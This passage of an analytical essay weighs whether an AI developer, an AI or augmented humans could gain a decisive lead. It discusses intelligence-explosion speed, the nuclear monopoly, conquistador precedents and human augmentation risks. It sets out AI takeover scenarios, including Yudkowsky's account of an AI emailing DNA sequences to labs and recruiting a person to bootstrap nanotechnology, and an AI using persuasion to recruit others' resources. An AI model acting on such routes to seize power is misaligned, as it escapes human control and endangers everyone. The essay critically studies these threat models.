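*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives reasons to expect something like that speed. Each year, human research effort grows by less than 5%, while AI research effort grows at least 25-fold, so total effort would start to grow very fast once the AI share rivalled the human one. The paper predicts a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years. To show how this would affect human decisions, it imagines the twentieth century happening ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours,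 and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. A government deciding whether to take over a leading laboratory would be under similar time pressure, and its officials would think no faster than before.

Forethought expects the acceleration to be greatest in fields that don't depend on slow or expensive experiments. A developer could therefore get far ahead in software while its rivals still had better factories and more weapons.

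The American monopoly on nuclear weapons shows how much can go wrong in that interval. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949 with the help of designs its spies had stolen. For those four years, the United States had the world's most destructive weapon and its largest economy, but it did not achieve complete domination. It had only about fifty bombs by the middle of 1948. Its leaders were also reluctant to start another world war, a reluctance that an AI or a more ruthless government might not share. If events had moved ten times as fast, the monopoly would have lasted about five months.

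Smaller forces have sometimes defeated larger ones. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. He also had tens of thousands of local allies, and smallpox killed a large part of the population he was fighting. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argued in a 2020 essay that conquests like this are precedents for an AI takeover, since they needed only modest advantages in technology and experience. Given the role of allies and smallpox, the example supports only the limited claim that the holder of a lead can recruit other people's resources instead of building its own. An AI that was good at persuasion might do this very effectively.

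Yudkowsky described a faster route in his 2008 chapter. An AI works out how proteins fold, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make them to order, and finds someone willing to mix the resulting proteins. These assemble into a simple molecular machine, which the AI uses to build better ones until it has nanotechnology. He guessed this might take a week, which is more than 19,000 years for a mind that thinks a million times as fast as ours. With nanotechnology, the AI would no longer need suppliers or allies.

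AI has since become very good at the first step. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins almost as accurately as laboratory experiments. It has been very useful to biologists but has not brought nanotechnology noticeably closer. Yudkowsky's AI would also have to design new machines and get them to work with hardly any failed trials. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarises an essay by JS Denain and Anson Ho, who complain that predictions of this kind often rest only on AI becoming more capable, without serious analysis of how hard the technology is to build. That is a fair criticism of the one-week timeline. It is weaker against the general claim that a much better designer would find some shortcut, but nobody can say how long the shortcut would take.

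Augmented children would give rivals far more warning. Suppose one country starts a large programme and another finds out when the first children are five. If the second country copies the method at once, its cohort will be about six years younger. The first country has a lead, but its children will spend most of the next fifteen years at school, which gives other governments time to decide how to respond that they would not have with uploads.

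### Humans and chimpanzees

The best example of a decisive lead in intellect is our own. Humans and chimpanzees shared a common ancestor some six or seven million years ago, and a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. There are now 8 billion people and probably fewer than 300,000 wild chimpanzees, whose survival depends on what people decide. Yudkowsky calls humanity a first mover. On the scale of evolution, our cousins were only slightly behind, yet we ended up with all the technology.

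For most of our history, our intellectual advantage over other animals gave us much less power than it does now. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, and until about 12,000 years ago our ancestors lived in small bands without farms or cities. A modern person alone in a forest with no tools would not dominate the local chimpanzees. Our advantage was the ability to accumulate knowledge, which took a very long time to turn into power.

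An experiment by Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007) suggests that ability came from our skill at learning from each other. They gave the same tasks to 105 children aged about two and a half and 106 chimpanzees. On tasks about space, quantity and cause and effect, both groups got about 68% right. On social tasks, such as learning a solution by watching someone else, the children got about 74% right and the chimpanzees about 36%. A species that learns well from its own members can keep what each generation discovers. Copies of an AI that pooled everything they learned would be better at this than we are, and wouldn't need hundreds of thousands of years.

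But a laboratory four months behind the leader can copy it, steal from it or buy its products, and so can the governments that would feel threatened. Chimpanzees could do none of this to us, and one that found a rifle could not learn to make another. The comparison therefore fits a contest between unaided people and a very advanced AI much better than one between two AI developers. It would start to fit the developers if the leader's AI made discoveries that a rival's AI could not understand even after seeing them.

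The case for a decisive lead hardly applies to early augmented people, because someone 2 SDs above the average can still explain most discoveries to other people, who can then use them. It might apply to the thousand people raised by 5 SDs, but there is no evidence about how well the rest of us would understand their discoveries.

### Augmented people who build AI

An augmented group that builds a self-improving AI doesn't have to outpace it. The group's own lead could be small and brief, provided it came in the right field at the right time. This would fit what Yudkowsky calls a first-mover effect, in which the outcome depends mainly on the character of whichever mind first crosses some threshold, such as self-improvement that sustains itself.

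He wrote that a person substantially smarter than any human would be a global catastrophic risk, because how much damage they could do would depend on how inventive they were. His first question about such a person was, "Creative enough to build their own recursively self-improving AI?"

Whether augmented people could do it alone depends on the kind of research it takes. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen contrasts "red" research, which puts proven ideas into enormous training runs, with "blue" research, which looks for new ideas and may need only ordinary computers. Augmented people could make little use of their extra ability in red research unless they joined a laboratory that owned a large data centre, and any lead would then belong to the laboratory. Blue research depends more on difficult ideas, so augmentation should speed it up more, and it is also harder for regulators to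 detect. The danger is that a small group finds a much cheaper way to build AI. That would probably require people well beyond the existing range of ability, since the quarter of a million people at 4 SDs above the mean have not found one.

The same people might instead work out how to make a seed AI safe. They would have to do this in time and get the method to whoever was about to build the first one, by working for that developer, persuading it to use the method, or persuading a government to require it. Benson-Tilsen's second essay raises the possibility that augmentation speeds up the whole race without changing the winner. Suppose safe AI needs thirty more years of research and dangerous AI needs twenty. If augmentation doubles the speed of both, they need fifteen and ten, and dangerous AI still comes first.

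The essay also includes an argument that the speed-up would favour dangerous research, meaning work on AI capabilities, over work on alignment, though Benson-Tilsen warns that he doesn't believe everything on his list. The argument is that capabilities work divides easily among many people and one result quickly leads to others, while alignment work is harder to divide and offers fewer places to start. Alignment would therefore benefit most from a few extraordinarily able people, while capabilities research would also benefit from a large number of moderately able ones. Going by the cohort figures, small gains produce almost entirely moderately able people, so if the argument is right, the forms of augmentation closest to being available look least useful for safety.

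### Arming the malevolent few

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu made a broader case in 2008 that enhancing people's intellect is dangerous. Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, quotes their five claims, which amount to the following:

1. It is much easier to cause great harm than to do an equal amount of good.
2. Scientific progress, which cognitive enhancement would speed up, makes it possible for ever smaller groups to harm millions.
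3. In so large a population, some people are bound to want to, unless humanity becomes morally much better.
4. Nobody can yet improve people's morals enough to prevent this, or is likely to soon.
5. So scientific progress is in one respect for the worse, and enhancement makes it more so until moral enhancement is available.

By moral enhancement they meant genetic or other biological treatments to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice, as well as ordinary teaching.

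Persson and Savulescu supported the first claim by pointing out that a gunman killed 32 people at Virginia Tech within minutes, while hardly anyone ever has the chance to save 32 lives that quickly. The philosopher John Harris countered with the passenger who overpowered a bomber on a flight to Detroit in 2009 and probably saved all 290 people on board. Persson and Savulescu (2011) replied in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* that a rescuer has to be present when many lives are already in danger, whereas most drivers could plough into a crowd on any day they chose. They compared life to a house of cards, which falls when someone removes a single card.

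They are right about that, and I think most readers would agree, but the size of the danger depends on the third claim, which is about numbers. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a million would like to cause a catastrophe, that one in a thousand is clever enough to do it, and that the two traits are unrelated. Among 8 billion people, eight would have both. If everyone became cleverer by one standard deviation and the task stayed equally hard, about 146 would. The number of people clever enough to work on defences would rise by the same factor, from 8 million to about 146 million, but one success by an attacker could outweigh many by defenders.

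In an early group of 10,000 augmented people, by contrast, the expected number who would like to cause a catastrophe is 0.01. Persson and Savulescu's argument therefore applies mainly to enhancement on a vast scale, which is decades away, while Yudkowsky's applies to a few people with very large gains. Neither gives much reason to fear a few thousand children with five extra IQ points, unless the people who raise them have some purpose of their own.

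Critics also objected that Persson and Savulescu's remedy, moral enhancement, depends on the scientific progress they fear. Fenton (2010) defended cognitive enhancement against them in *The perils of failing to enhance*. Gordon and Ragonese argue in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* that holding back cognitive enhancement would also delay moral enhancement, because developing it requires more science. But Persson and Savulescu had denied wanting to hold cognitive enhancement back. They had called progress worse in one respect, not overall, and they asked why society couldn't speed up research and direct some of it towards moral enhancement.

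Harris thought greater intelligence would itself help people morally, because prejudice usually rests on false beliefs that better reasoning can correct. That may be true of many bigots, but it is less reassuring about someone who understands the facts and wants to kill many people.

### Benson-Tilsen's replies

Benson-Tilsen addresses the same worry as it applies to AI. His quickest argument in *HIA and X-risk part 1* is a "reversal test", which Bostrom and Ord published in 2006 to expose bias towards the status quo. He thinks that making humanity less intelligent would not reduce the risk from AI, and that it would be a strange coincidence if the present level of intelligence were exactly the safest. He concludes that raising it would probably reduce the risk.

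The first answer isn't obvious, because if people had been a little less clever, they might not have been able to build advanced AI for another century, or at all. In his second essay, Benson-Tilsen adds that the present level could be special because laws and institutions have adapted to it. People outside the usual range might be harder to regulate, at least until society adjusted. The test is useful against someone who assumes that any change must be bad, but it can't replace an estimate of what this change would do.

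He also argues that widely available augmentation would strengthen the majority who don't want anyone to build dangerous AI, because they would become better at solving problems, including how to control the minority who do. Whether that would be enough depends on how much damage one person can do before anyone stops them. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2008 that a strategy based on the majority works only if a single defector can't cause a global catastrophe. If one small group could start an intelligence explosion, millions of clever law-abiding people might not be enough to prevent it. Access to augmentation would also be narrow at first, even if no one intended that, and Benson-Tilsen acknowledges that a large early cohort might form a close community and concentrate power.

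Benson-Tilsen's third argument starts from almost the same observation as Persson and Savulescu's. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but helping the patient takes much more knowledge. Persson and Savulescu conclude from such cases that more ability is dangerous, whereas Benson-Tilsen concludes that it mostly helps the surgeon, because someone who only wants to do harm already has enough. Which of them is right depends on how hard the harm is to carry out. If it is already within reach, extra intelligence adds few new attackers and may produce a defence. If it is slightly too hard for nearly everyone, extra intelligence could make it possible. Advanced AI looks more like the first case, since unaugmented researchers are already making rapid progress on it, while an engineered pandemic that one person could start may be closer to the second.

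Finally, he expects more intelligent researchers to understand the danger better and to stop. If many people who were plainly cleverer than today's AI researchers agreed that the work was lethal, those researchers would find it hard to dismiss them as ignorant. But so far, recognizing the danger has not led the leading AI companies to stop. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, yet all three companies, each facing rivals, carried on building more capable systems.

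The reader who counted 11 million people above IQ 145 drew a similar conclusion, arguing that intelligence may have surprisingly little to do with good strategic judgement because almost none of those people are working on the problem. Benson-Tilsen replied that such judgement probably needs high intelligence and other, unknown traits, and that more intelligence would help those who already have the traits. That is plausible, but it means that raising IQ alone would produce many intelligent people who lack good judgement for each one who has it.

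In *New cause area*, Benson-Tilsen estimates that having a way out of the danger in 40 years instead of 50 would reduce the risk of extinction by perhaps a percentage point, even if AI is likely to arrive within 15 years. But without a long pause in AI development, a child augmented today would be too young to help make the first seed AI safe or to build it.
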